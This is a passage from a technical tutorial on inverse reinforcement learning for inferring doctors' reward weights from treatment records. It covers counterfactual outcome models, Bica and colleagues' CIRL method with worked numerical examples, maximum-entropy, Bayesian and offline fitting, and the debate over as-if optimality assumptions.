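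$$\text{outcome error} - \lambda \times \text{treatment-guessing error},$$

so the summary improves when the guesses get worse. The number $\lambda$ sets how much balance counts.

The test used simulated lung-cancer patients whose treatment depended on the recent size of their tumours. When this dependence was strongest, adding balancing to the network cut its error in one-step predictions by 48.1%.

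The table of severe and mild patients shows how balancing can go wrong. Severity predicts both the treatment and the outcome. If the history contains nothing else, a summary must drop severity to carry no information about the treatment. The model then predicts 0.52 with treatment and 0.48 without, which are the misleading raw averages. In practice $\lambda$ limits the balancing, so the network can keep some information about severity, but nothing guarantees that it keeps enough.

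CRN and the IRL method built on it both rely on the claim that balancing removes the bias, which later researchers dispute. *Bayesian Neural Controlled Differential Equations for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2023) warns that balancing may increase bias, and *DeepBlip* (2025) calls CRN's adjustment heuristic. In *IGC-Net for conditional average potential outcome estimation over time*, Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2024) argue that balancing was designed to reduce variance in small samples, and that CRN's predictions over several steps would stay biased even with unlimited data. Their alternative, IGC-Net, performs G-computation as a chain of regressions inside one neural network.

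They compared the methods on 25 vital signs from real intensive-care patients, with simulated outcomes so that the right answers were known. These are the average errors with 3,000 training patients:

| Method | Adjustment | Error two steps ahead | Error six steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRN | Balancing | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| RMSN | Weighting | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| G-Net | G-computation by simulating later measurements | 0.54 | 1.11 |
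| IGC-Net | G-computation by regression | 0.24 | 0.48 |

IGC-Net did best, but its designers ran the comparison. CRN beat two methods that adjust correctly in theory, so a biased but stable estimate can be more accurate with a few thousand patients.

The objection about predicting several steps ahead matters less for the reward, which depends on outcomes only one step ahead. For one step, ordinary regression on the full history is correct in principle. When Bica and colleagues replaced CRN with ordinary regression to predict the next history, their method still found that the simulated doctor cared more about side effects than about tumour volume, but the weights varied much more from run to run. When they used only the current measurements, the method failed to recover the weights. An auditor could replace the outcome model with a newer estimator and check whether the weights change.

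### When the expert always makes the same choice

An exactly optimal doctor who is never indifferent between actions always takes the same action after a given history. The other actions then have zero probability, which violates overlap. Frauen and colleagues note that in practice the assumptions rule out deterministic treatment.

The aggressive doctor from the first example treats every patient who resembles A, so the records contain no untreated patient like A, and more records from this doctor won't add one. A neural network will still output a number for the missing row, but it will extrapolate from patients with other histories. An auditor who assumes exact maximisation therefore can't also rely on the records for the outcomes of actions the expert rejected.

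Bica and colleagues point out that a stochastic expert satisfies overlap, and they trained their simulated doctors to be stochastic. Real doctors vary too, but a small probability of choosing an action may be of little use for estimating its effects. If a Boltzmann-rational doctor chooses between two actions whose scaled values differ by 5, the doctor picks the worse one with probability $1/(1+e^5)$, or about 0.7%. About seven of 1,000 such patients would receive it, and the stronger the doctor's preference, the fewer examples the data contain of the alternative.

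Those seven patients may also be unusual. When a doctor treats 993 patients and leaves seven alone, the likely reason is that the doctor knew something about the seven, perhaps that their kidneys were failing. If this isn't on record, the cases that provide overlap are the ones that violate the assumption of no hidden confounders. (The method of Benac and colleagues measures how much missing information it would take to make such choices look optimal.)

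Pooling records from several doctors can help, since one may treat patients whom another would not. But if the doctors differ because they want different things, no single set of weights describes the pooled decisions. The auditor could use everyone's records to estimate the outcomes and then fit separate weights for each doctor. This works best when the doctors record the same information and differ because of habit or training, not because they see different patients. A clinical trial would be better because it assigns treatments at random, but trials are expensive and often exclude patients who are common in ordinary practice.

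### Replacing many futures with their average

To score a policy over several visits, Bica and colleagues need to know what the doctor would see next. They extend the history with the action and its expected outcome:

$$h' = (h, a, \mathbb{E}[Y[a] \mid h]).$$

This treats the average result as if it were certain to happen. In section two's blood-pressure example, using an average caused trouble because the reward was curved. Here it can cause trouble even with a linear reward, because doctors respond to what they see.

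Suppose one drug leaves half of patients with a tumour of 0.1 and half with 0.7, and another leaves everyone at 0.35. The drugs have the same side effects, so we can ignore those. At the next visit the doctor can wait, which leaves the tumour as it is, or operate, which removes it but causes side effects of 0.4. Nothing later matters, and the weights on tumour and side effects are both -1.

After the first drug, the doctor waits when the tumour is 0.1 and operates when it is 0.7. The value of the next visit is $(-0.1 - 0.4)/2 = -0.25$. The averaged history instead contains a single patient with a tumour of 0.4, whose value is -0.4 whatever the doctor does. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the totals are:

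| Drug | True total | Total using the average outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Variable result | $-0.40 - 0.225 = -0.625$ | $-0.40 - 0.36 = -0.76$ |
| Same result for everyone | $-0.35 - 0.315 = -0.665$ | $-0.665$ |

The variable drug is better because the doctor can operate on only the patients who need surgery, but the calculation with averages favours the other drug. A doctor who chooses correctly would therefore look mistaken, or the fit would change the weights to explain the choice.

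*Planning with Expectation Models* (2019) proves that using the average loses nothing if the value of a situation is linear in its features. In the example, the value isn't linear because the doctor switches from waiting to operating at 0.4. *Planning with Expectation Models for Control* (2021) shows that using the average is invalid for action-values when results are uncertain, even if each action's value is linear, because the best action can depend on the result. This objection applies to Bica and colleagues, who use action-values to find the best policy for each set of weights. Their simulation, which was much more predictable than intensive-care patients are, could hardly have revealed the problem. Its random variation had a standard deviation of 0.1 on a tumour scale that runs up to 50.

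An analyst can preserve the spread of possible next histories by simulating many of them and averaging their values. G-Net simulates later measurements this way, but it has to learn their whole distribution, and it had the largest error in the six-step comparison. IGC-Net doesn't have to learn that distribution, but it predicts the outcome of a treatment sequence fixed in advance, whereas a doctor's policy responds to each new measurement.

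### The analyst's forecast and the doctor's

Even if the analyst's estimates are perfect, they describe what would have happened, while the doctor acted on expectations of what would happen. Bica and colleagues don't assume that the doctor shares the analyst's causal assumptions.

A doctor who wants smaller tumours could still make the mistake that the analyst has corrected. Having seen treated patients end up with tumour volumes of 0.52 and untreated patients with 0.48, the doctor might conclude that the treatment does harm and stop giving it. The analyst, who knows that the treatment reduces tumour volume by 0.2, would then wrongly infer that the doctor cares little about tumours or a great deal about side effects, when the doctor stopped because of a false belief about the treatment.

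The analyst may also have learned from patients whom the doctor had not yet seen. A model trained on ten years of records can reflect evidence about a drug that nobody had in the first year. To explain a decision from that year, an auditor could train the outcome model only on earlier cases, which would at least exclude later evidence. The full ten years are more useful for judging whether the decision was good for the patient. Neither model shows what the doctor believed, so for future audits a hospital could ask its doctors to write down, before they choose, the tumour volume and side effects they expect from each option.

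## Fitting the reward weights

Once the analyst can estimate the outcomes of every action, only the weights are unknown. Counterfactual IRL (CIRL), the method of Bica and colleagues, searches for weights under which the best policy would produce about the same long-run tumour volume and side effects as the doctor's decisions.

### From single decisions to totals

The totals are the policy's *feature expectations*. If $\phi(h,a)$ is the list of what-if outcomes of action $a$ after history $h$, they are

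$$\mu^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(h_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\Big].$$

With a linear reward, the average value of a policy is $w \cdot \mu^{\pi}$. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same average value under any weights, even if they treat different patients.

For the expert, the analyst computes a discounted total $c_i$ for each of $N$ recorded patients and takes the average:

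$$c_i = \phi(h_0^i,a_0^i) + \gamma\,\phi(h_1^i,a_1^i) + \dots + \gamma^{T_i}\,\phi(h_{T_i}^i,a_{T_i}^i), \qquad \mu^{E} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_N}{N}.$$

These totals use the outcome model's predictions for the actions the doctor took, so an error in that model affects the expert's totals too.

Each total runs to the patient's last recorded visit, $T_i$, so comparing totals can mislead when records have different lengths. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a patient who dies after three visits with a tumour volume of 0.9 contributes about 2.7 to the tumour total, while one who lives through 20 visits with a volume of 0.2 contributes about 3.6. The early death therefore looks like the better result on tumour volume alone. An auditor whose records include deaths should make death a separate outcome.

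CIRL begins with random weights and finds the policy that is optimal for them. It then repeats these steps:

1. Estimate the candidate policy's feature expectations.
2. Compare them with the expert's, and use the difference to set new weights.
3. Find the policy that is optimal for the new weights, which becomes the next candidate.

For the third step, Bica and colleagues use Q-learning with a recurrent neural network that takes the whole history as input. The outcome model supplies both the reward and the predicted next history.

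### Counterfactual μ-learning

The first step is hard because a candidate policy may treat patients whom the doctor left untreated, and the records don't show how those patients would have responded. Abbeel and Ng could run each candidate in a simulator and average the results, but a hospital has no such simulator. The deep successor feature network learns from the recorded sequences alone, although according to Bica and colleagues its estimates are heavily biased unless the first candidate already resembles the expert.

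*Counterfactual μ-learning* is a compromise. It takes a real history from the records, uses the outcome model to predict one visit ahead, and relies on its own current estimate for everything after that. The update is

$$\hat\mu^{\pi}(h,a) \leftarrow \hat\mu^{\pi}(h,a) + \alpha\Big(\phi(h,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid h')}\big[\hat\mu^{\pi}(h',a')\big] - \hat\mu^{\pi}(h,a)\Big),$$

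where $h'$ is the predicted next history and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the estimate.

Suppose the current estimate for treating a patient is (5.5, 3.0), with tumour volume first and side effects second. The outcome model predicts (0.4, 0.5) for the next visit, and the estimate from that visit onwards is (5.0, 3.0). At $\gamma = 0.9$ the target is $(0.4 + 4.5,\ 0.5 + 2.7) = (4.9, 3.2)$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, to (5.44, 3.02).

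Q-learning methods estimate a policy's value the same way, except that each entry here is a list of outcomes instead of a single score. Once the estimates converge, the analyst averages them over the patients' first histories to get the policy's feature expectations.

Bica and colleagues used 20,000 training steps to find each candidate and another 20,000 to evaluate it. They allowed up to 50 rounds, so a full run can take about two million steps. The predicted next history contains an average outcome, so the problem with the two drugs in the previous section applies here too.

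### One round by hand

CIRL chooses new weights using the *projection method*, which Abbeel and Ng introduced in 2004. In this invented example, we multiply the feature expectations by $1-\gamma$ to put them on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the random starting weights lead to a policy that never treats.

| Policy | Tumour volume | Side effects | Score with first weights | Score with second weights |
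|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never treat | 0.70 | 0.15 | -0.18 | -0.41 |
| Always treat | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.06 | -0.41 |
| Expert | 0.40 | 0.35 | -0.05 | -0.37 |

The first weights are the expert's totals minus those of the first candidate:

$$(0.40, 0.35) - (0.70, 0.15) = (-0.30, +0.20).$$

The weight on side effects is positive, as if the doctor wanted patients to have them. This is because the method has so far compared the doctor only with a policy of never treating, which would cause fewer side effects. If always treating is the best policy for these weights, it becomes the second candidate.

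The method now draws a line between the two candidates and finds the point on it closest to the expert. Writing $\bar\mu$ for the current point and $\mu^{\text{new}}$ for the new candidate, the closest point is

$$\bar\mu + \frac{(\mu^{\text{new}}-\bar\mu)\cdot(\mu^{E}-\bar\mu)}{\lVert\mu^{\text{new}}-\bar\mu\rVert^2}\,(\mu^{\text{new}}-\bar\mu).$$

The fraction is $0.24/0.4525 = 0.53$, which puts the point at about (0.435, 0.389). A hospital would get these averages by randomly assigning 53% of its patients to constant treatment and the rest to no treatment.

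The next weights are the expert's totals minus this point, or about (-0.035, -0.039). Scaled so their absolute values sum to 1, they are (-0.47, -0.53). The weight on side effects has changed sign because the doctor's patients have both smaller tumours and fewer side effects than patients at the hospital that assigns treatment at random. The doctor must be somewhat successful at choosing whom to treat.

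The new weights are perpendicular to the line between the two extreme policies, so they give both policies the same score. The next candidate therefore has to score higher than both, presumably by treating selectively.

### When to stop and which weights to keep

The distance between the expert and the projected point has fallen from 0.36 to 0.052. CIRL stops when this distance drops below a threshold, which Bica and colleagues set at 0.001, or after a maximum number of rounds.

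Suppose the next candidate reaches (0.35, 0.30), better than the expert on both outcomes. Projecting again gives a point at about (0.3989, 0.3511), only 0.0016 from the expert. The next weights would be (+0.0011, -0.0011), or about (+0.51, -0.49) after scaling, as if the doctor wanted larger tumours. The difference is so small that an error of 0.002 in the expert's average tumour volume could reverse the sign of the tumour weight.

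*Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019) identifies the projection method as a case of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a standard way of minimising a function over a restricted set. Here the function is the squared distance to the expert's feature expectations, and the set contains all feature expectations that a policy or mixture of policies can achieve. Each round's weights guide the search by giving the direction in which that distance falls fastest. That direction can change abruptly close to the expert.

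CIRL therefore returns the weights whose optimal policy came closest to the expert, which may not be the last ones. The three candidates so far are 0.36, 0.32 and 0.07 away, so the method would keep (-0.47, -0.53) until a later candidate came closer.

It also returns all the candidate policies, which the analyst can mix to match the expert more closely. In this example, an exact match comes from never treating 27% of patients, always treating 30%, and using the selective policy for the remaining 42% (figures are rounded). Each patient is randomly assigned one policy at the first visit and stays on it. The mixture reproduces the doctor's average results, but it is not a plausible description of how the doctor works. It is useful for imitating those results, but an auditor should read the weights instead.

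### What the guarantee covers

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers performance, not recovery of the true weights. Suppose a policy's feature expectations are within $\epsilon$ of the expert's, and the expert's true weights $w^*$ have sizes that add up to at most 1. Then

$$|w^*\cdot\mu^{\pi} - w^*\cdot\mu^{E}| \;\le\; \lVert w^*\rVert\,\lVert\mu^{\pi}-\mu^{E}\rVert \;\le\; \epsilon.$$

The policy earns nearly the same reward as the expert whatever the true weights are, so an auditor can't identify those weights from a good match. The exact mixture above would earn as much as the doctor even if the doctor preferred more side effects to fewer.

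The guarantee also specifies how many recorded cases are enough. For $k$ outcomes and a failure probability of $\delta$, it asks for

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

With two outcomes and $\gamma = 0.99$, it takes about 175,000 cases to have a 95% probability of getting within 1 point of the expert on totals that can reach 100. This is a worst-case figure. In Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment, two minutes of demonstration were enough to imitate each of five driving styles, including one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible.

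They published some of the weights behind those imitations, and most make sense. The weight on collisions is negative for the careful driver and positive for the reckless one. Another driver stayed off the road on the right and returned only to hit cars in the right lane. This driver spent 71% of the time off the road and the imitation spent 73%, yet the weights on the off-road strip and the right lane are almost equal (0.056 and 0.059). The published list omits nine of the 15 features, which might explain the mismatch, but a reader couldn't have worked out the driver's plan from these two weights.

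The fitted weights also depend on the units of the features. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) argues that even the performance guarantee holds only if the analyst's scaling of the features matches the true one. In the worked example, if the analyst divides tumour volume by 150 instead of 50, the gap between the expert and the first candidate shrinks from -0.30 to -0.10. The first weight on tumour volume shrinks by the same factor, but it should have tripled to express the same preference. In the units on the patient's chart, the tumour now counts for only a ninth as much. The second weights avoid this problem because two policies and two outcomes leave only one possible direction. With more outcomes, the scale can affect every round.

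CIRL is further limited because it matches *predicted* outcomes, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee does not cover errors in the model that predicts them.

### Testing the fit on a simulated doctor

Nobody knows the true weights behind real treatment records, such as those of the intensive-care patients on antibiotics, so Bica and colleagues simulated doctors with weights they chose. In each simulation, a doctor decided at up to 20 visits whether to treat a patient, and the patient's tumour and side effects depended on the previous five visits. The simulated records contained 10,000 trajectories.

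The researchers compared five methods:

- CIRL.
- MB(h), which replaces the outcome model with ordinary regression on the history.
- MB(x), which uses only the current measurements.
- DSFN, the deep successor feature network.
- DSFN(h), a version of DSFN that reads histories.

Each method was run ten times on a doctor with reward weights of (-0.3, -0.7) and a discount factor of 0.99, to test whether it recovered the weights. Of the three methods with readable weights, CIRL came closest to the true ones.

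For other doctors, Bica and colleagues report only how well the learned policies performed. The table shows each policy's average total reward on new simulated patients, where values closer to zero are better. Each column gives the doctor's discount factor and weights.

| Method | 0.99, (-0.3, -0.7) | 0.99, (-0.7, -0.3) | 0.99, (-0.5, -0.5) | 0.5, (-0.3, -0.7) | 0.5, (-0.7, -0.3) | 0.5, (-0.5, -0.5) |
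|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MB(x) | -3.78 | -4.42 | -4.90 | -4.51 | -4.53 | -4.54 |
| MB(h) | -3.23 | -4.10 | -4.63 | -4.43 | -3.54 | -4.35 |
| DSFN | -3.56 | -4.32 | -3.77 | -4.11 | -3.07 | -4.67 |
| DSFN(h) | -3.31 | -4.33 | -3.60 | -3.95 | -3.05 | -4.61 |
| CIRL | -2.89 | -3.92 | -3.41 | -2.79 | -2.91 | -4.27 |
| Expert | -2.72 | -3.61 | -2.81 | -2.65 | -2.36 | -3.97 |

CIRL has the best score of the five in every column, but its distance from the expert ranges from 0.14 for the short-sighted cautious doctor to 0.60 for the far-sighted doctor with equal weights.

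The next table shows how often each policy chose the same action as the doctor, for five of the six doctors.

| Method | 0.99, (-0.3, -0.7) | 0.99, (-0.7, -0.3) | 0.5, (-0.3, -0.7) | 0.5, (-0.7, -0.3) | 0.5, (-0.5, -0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MB(x) | 62.5% | 61.4% | 52.4% | 60.1% | 71.8% |
| MB(h) | 77.8% | 70.2% | 66.3% | 70.2% | 75.6% |
| DSFN | 75.4% | 68.4% | 80.2% | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| DSFN(h) | 76.3% | 67.5% | 80.4% | 71.0% | 70.2% |
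| CIRL | 81.8% | 75.5% | 89.5% | 73.2% | 80.4% |

For the doctor used in the weight test, CIRL matched 81.8% of actions and MB(h) matched 77.8%. CIRL's advantage is modest considering how much more the MB(h) weights varied between runs.

Bica and colleagues trained the simulated expert to maximise its reward, then made it stochastic by having it choose actions with probabilities that depended on their value. This randomness limits how accurate any prediction of its actions can be. If a doctor picks the better action 85% of the time, a policy that always picks the better action will match only 85% of the doctor's decisions. The tables don't give this limit for the simulated expert, so 81.8% might be close to it or well below it.

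The test also favoured CIRL because the true reward was linear in the same two outcomes that the method used, and because the method was given the true discount factor. The test is good evidence that CIRL can recover the weights when these assumptions hold, but it covers only one pair of weights.

### Maximum-entropy fitting

CIRL's candidates are strict maximisers, so none of them treats similar patients differently at random. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) used noisy, imperfect data to model how people drive and navigate. They gave every sequence of decisions a probability, with worse sequences less likely but still possible.

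The modern version assumes that the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices. As Kang shows, this leads to

$$\pi(a\mid h) = \frac{e^{Q(h,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(h,a')}}, \qquad Q(h,a) = R(h,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sum_{a'} e^{Q(h',a')}\Big].$$

The logarithm of the sum is a soft version of the maximum. It is never below the best action's value, and with two actions it exceeds that value by at most $\log 2$. The analyst then looks for the weights that make the recorded decisions most probable.

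Patients A and B from the first section show how much this assumption adds. Treating either one reduces tumour volume by 0.30, at a cost of 0.30 of side effects for A and 0.10 for B. Suppose only the next visit counts, and a doctor treats 23% of patients like A and 55% of patients like B. The logarithms of the odds are -1.2 and 0.2, so

$$0.30\,|w_u| - 0.30\,|w_z| = -1.2, \qquad 0.30\,|w_u| - 0.10\,|w_z| = 0.2.$$

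The solution is $|w_u| = 3$ and $|w_z| = 7$. Strict maximisation could only place the ratio between one third and one, and it cannot explain why a doctor would treat some patients like A and not others unless the two actions are exactly tied. The softmax model gives an exact ratio because it assumes that how often the doctor treats reflects how strong the preference is. If the doctor's choices vary for some other reason, that precision is unwarranted.

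The size of the weights now also measures how consistently a doctor follows their priorities. A doctor with weights of (-0.3, -0.7) would treat 47% of patients like A, which is close to choosing at random. Multiplying both weights by ten would keep the priorities the same but make the choices less random.

Kang also proves that the model is equivalent to a standard one in economics, in which the expert always picks the best option but responds to random influences that the analyst can't see. The 23% of patients like A who got treatment may each have had an unrecorded reason for it, or the doctor may have been inconsistent. The two models imply exactly the same records, so the analyst can't tell from the data which is right.

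Maximum-entropy fitting returns a set of weights and a stochastic policy. It requires a model of how situations develop, because the values have to be recalculated for each new set of weights. Bica and colleagues rejected the original version because of this requirement. An analyst could use the outcome model, but its errors would carry over into the fit.

### Bayesian fitting

A single set of weights hides how uncertain the analyst should be. Ramachandran and Amir instead return a probability distribution over rewards. The analyst starts with a *prior*, which gives the plausibility of each reward before seeing any data, and updates it by how well each reward predicts the decisions:

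$$P(R\mid D) \propto P(D\mid R)\,P(R).$$

$P(D\mid R)$ usually comes from a model of a Boltzmann-rational expert, who chooses an action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q(h,a)}$. A larger $\beta$ means a more consistent expert.

Suppose the analyst considers only three doctors possible, all equally likely: an aggressive one (-0.7, -0.3), a balanced one (-0.5, -0.5) and a cautious one (-0.3, -0.7). Again, only the next visit counts. The records show ten patients like A, three of whom received treatment.

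| Assumed consistency | Aggressive | Balanced | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 10$ | 0.5% | 33% | 66% |
| $\beta = 1$ | 26% | 33% | 41% |

The same ten decisions nearly rule out the aggressive doctor when $\beta = 10$ but hardly distinguish the three doctors when $\beta = 1$, so an auditor who reports the first row has to justify choosing $\beta = 10$.

Real problems have too many possible rewards to list. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) describes the standard solution, Markov chain Monte Carlo. The algorithm starts from a random reward and proposes a small change. It accepts the change if the new reward is more probable, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the new reward's probability divided by the old one's. After many steps, it has visited each region of rewards in proportion to its probability. This can be slow, because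 each proposal normally requires computing new action-values.

If the analyst needs a single answer, they can use the average of the sampled rewards. Ramachandran and Amir showed that its optimal policy loses the least on average. An auditor would usually learn more from the whole distribution. For example, if tumour volume outweighs side effects in only 60% of the samples, the records don't justify calling the doctor aggressive.

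*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists another advantage, that the data can consist of partial demonstrations or even isolated decisions, which suits hospital records with gaps. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the analyst can also replace the Boltzmann model with another model of the expert without changing the rest of the method. That paper mostly treats the probabilities of what follows each action as fixed, so the spread of its results doesn't include uncertainty about them. In a hospital, those probabilities would come from an outcome model, and the distribution over weights would be too narrow unless the analyst accounted for that model's uncertainty.

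### Offline methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods try to avoid solving a new decision problem for each set of weights. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) presents GenPQR, which uses the same softmax model and works from a fixed set of records. First, an ordinary classifier estimates how likely the doctor is to choose each action. A series of regressions then estimates how much of each action's appeal comes from its immediate reward and how much from later visits.

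The analyst has to fix part of the reward in advance, because many rewards fit the same behaviour. One of them is just the logarithm of the doctor's own action probabilities, which fits perfectly and explains nothing. A common choice is to give one action, such as not treating, a reward of zero in every situation. Calling that action $a_0$, the calculation is

$$Q(h,a) = \log\pi(a\mid h) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(h',a_0)\big], \qquad R(h,a) = Q(h,a) - Q(h,a_0).$$

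If only the next visit counts, the reward for treating patient A is $\log 0.23 - \log 0.77 = -1.2$, and for B it is 0.2. These are the same log-odds as before, and a regression on the what-if outcomes would again give weights of -3 and -7.

This choice makes the weights harder to interpret when later visits count. An untreated tumour is bad for the patient, so a reward based on outcomes can't always be zero for "do not treat". Forcing it to zero moves the later consequences of treatment into its immediate reward. In the first section's longer example, the cautious doctor scored treating patient A 0.12 below not treating on next-visit outcomes alone, but 0.033 above once the visit after that counted at $\gamma = 0.9$. GenPQR would assign treating a positive reward. An analyst who explained that reward by next-visit outcomes alone would wrongly conclude that the doctor cared more about the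 tumour than about side effects. To avoid this, the analyst can require the reward to be linear in the outcomes from the start, or fix its average level with separate data on outcomes, which GenPQR also allows.

In simulations with 2,500 trajectories and 40 possible actions, GenPQR's mean squared error in the reward stayed below 0.5, while that of DeepPQR, an earlier method that relies on examples of the zero-reward action, rose above 4. GenPQR requires every action to have some chance of occurring. Its error bound grows when the expert is nearly deterministic, because the logarithm of a probability close to zero is hard to estimate, so the method works worst on the most consistent doctors.

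Another offline method, from *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025), explicitly assumes that every expert follows the optimal policy of the maximum-entropy model. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) also trains without new experiments or simulated runs, and aims to shorten training. The researchers judged the rewards it recovered in a maze task and a robot-kitchen task by training a new policy on each reward and running it in the original environment. A hospital can't try out a policy on patients to check an audit, and even a successful trial would show only that the reward produces good behaviour.

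## Deciding how optimal to assume the expert is

Every fitting method in the previous section makes an assumption about how well the expert chooses. CIRL compares the doctor with strict maximisers, while the maximum-entropy and Bayesian methods allow for noise. The analyst chooses this assumption before seeing any weights. Its implications are easy to lose track of because people use "the expert is optimal" for claims of very different strength.

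### Computation, behaviour and summary

The strongest version of the optimality assumption is that the doctor forecasts the tumour volume and side effects for each action, weighs them and picks the action with the best total. This *computation claim* is about how the doctor reasons, so an auditor would test it by interviewing doctors or watching them work.

A weaker version, the *behaviour claim*, is that the doctor takes the actions such a calculation would recommend, always or with some noise. The doctor could learn to do this through habit, training or imitation. Comparing the recorded actions with the recommended ones tests this claim.

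The weakest version, the *summary claim*, is only that the best-fitting weights describe the record usefully. Even if a doctor often acted in ways that no weights would recommend, the weights could still capture the main difference between this doctor and a colleague. To test this claim, the auditor should check whether the weights predict decisions left out of the fit, and whether they do so better than an equally short description.

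Suppose that treatment halves any tumour and adds 0.2 of side effects, and that only the next visit counts. A doctor who has never weighed one outcome against another follows a hospital protocol to treat tumours of 0.4 or more. Maximising a reward with weights of (-0.5, -0.5) on tumour volume and side effects gives the same rule. For a tumour of volume $x$, shrinking the tumour adds $0.5 \times x/2 = 0.25x$ to the reward and the side effects subtract $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$, so treatment is worthwhile from $x = 0.4$ upwards. The behaviour claim is therefore true of every decision this doctor makes, even though the computation claim is false.

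### How much failure CIRL allows

Bica and colleagues reject the computation claim, and they don't assume that doctors use a linear model. Their position on behaviour is less clear. They describe the expert as trying to maximise a reward, perhaps without success, which seems to leave room for mistakes.

CIRL's fitting procedure compares the doctor only with strict maximisers and has no term for mistakes, so a consistent mistake is fitted as a preference. Imagine a doctor with equal weights who judges scans by eye and underestimates every tumour by 0.1, while the record contains accurate measurements. This doctor treats only tumours of 0.5 or more. The weights that put the threshold at 0.5 are about (-0.44, -0.56), so an auditor would conclude that the doctor minds side effects more than tumours. This error comes from assuming that the doctor's actions are the best ones for some set of weights,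 so denying that doctors calculate doesn't prevent it.

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021), a later paper by three of the four researchers who developed CIRL, sorts IRL methods by the kind of expert each one assumes. It lists maximum-margin methods, the family that includes CIRL, under experts who are deterministic and optimal.

CIRL recovered the weights of a simulated doctor whose only departure from optimality was some randomness in choosing treatments. (The printed formula for this randomness uses the value of one action, whereas a Boltzmann-rational doctor would respond to the difference between the values of the two actions.) Bica and colleagues did not test the method on a doctor with a systematic bias, such as the one who misjudges scans.

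The paper also overstates its result at one point, when it says that the model fitted to the antibiotics records is identifying "the factors that are driving the decision-making of the clinician". Temperature had the largest weight, but a doctor who followed a protocol based on some other sign of infection could produce the same weight if the two signs usually appeared together. Finding out what drives the decisions would require studying how the doctors make them.

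Jarrett and colleagues defend assumptions of this kind by calling them "active specifications". They claim only that the fitted quantities offer an as-if interpretation of the behaviour, not that they explain what happens in a clinician's brain. They argue that since some specification is unavoidable, the analyst should decide which quantities to fix and which to infer. Most IRL fixes perfect optimality and infers the reward. A hospital board that already knows how it wants doctors to weigh tumours against side effects could instead fix those weights and infer how consistently the doctors follow them.

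Calling the optimality assumption a specification is a reasonable defence of a conditional statement, such as "If we describe this doctor as a maximiser, the best description has equal weights." That statement can be correct even though the doctor follows a protocol. But an auditor who drops the "if" and reports that the doctor values tumours and side effects equally is making a factual claim, and the specification provides no evidence for it. The specification can also fit badly, since the procedure will return a set of weights even if the doctor's choices follow none.

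### The argument over as-if models

Economists have argued about this since the 1950s. Friedman (1953) argued in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* that a theory should be judged by its predictions, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. A later book about the essay, with the same title, describes it as the most cited and most controversial work on method in twentieth-century economics.

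One of his examples is the position of leaves on a tree. If each leaf deliberately sought as much sunlight as possible, knew the relevant physics and could move instantly to any free spot, leaves would be denser on the south side, but less so where something shaded that side. This is what we see. The hypothesis is only that the density of leaves is the same as if they did all this, not that they actually do.

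Friedman's human example is an expert billiard player, whose shots we could predict by assuming the player calculates every angle. We trust the prediction because someone who couldn't get roughly the same results would not be an expert. Friedman extends the argument to firms. They don't solve equations to maximise expected returns, but a firm that falls too far short of the maximum loses resources and eventually closes.

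Friedman also required a hypothesis to specify the circumstances in which its formula works. The formula for a body falling in a vacuum works well for a compact ball dropped from a roof, but it fails for a feather or a ball dropped from 30,000 feet. An auditor who reports reward weights should likewise report the patients, treatments and period for which the weights predicted the doctor's decisions.

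His argument about survival is weaker for doctors than for billiard players or firms. A billiard player sees at once whether the ball went in. A doctor whose treatment threshold is slightly too high may never find out, because patients vary so much, and probably won't lose a job over it. Any selection among doctors may also favour something other than good treatment decisions. If hospitals dismiss doctors who attract lawsuits, those who remain may behave as if they were avoiding lawsuits. In a reward with terms only for tumours and side effects, that behaviour would appear as caution about side effects.

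Berg and Gigerenzer (2010), in *As-If Behavioral Economics*, criticise the as-if approach, mainly as used in behavioural economics. The field promised more realistic accounts of how people decide, but in their view it mostly kept the old model of people maximising a weighted sum and added parameters with psychological names.

One objection to explaining behaviour with fitted preferences is that the explanation can be circular. One well-known model assigns people who share money equally in an experiment a non-zero weight on other people's payoffs, then uses that weight to explain the sharing. A careless audit would make the same mistake if it inferred a large weight on tumour volume from how often a doctor treats, then explained the frequent treatment by the doctor's strong concern about tumours. The weight explains something only if it also predicts decisions that were not used to fit it.

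They give an example of how much difference this can make. Cumulative prospect theory is a model of choices between gambles with five adjustable parameters. When researchers chose the parameters to fit 100 pairs of gambles, the model matched the majority's choice 99% of the time. With parameters taken from an earlier study, it matched only 75%. The priority heuristic, a simple rule that considers one reason at a time and has no adjustable parameters, matched 85%. Gigerenzer helped develop the heuristic, so this comparison is not neutral, but that doesn't affect the drop from 99% to 75%.

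Friedman could accept this result, because by his standard a heuristic that predicts better is a better model, whether or not people use it. The result also doesn't show that people use the heuristic, since the evidence for both models consists of choices. An audit of one doctor has a further problem, because a model can predict what most people choose and still predict an individual's choices poorly.

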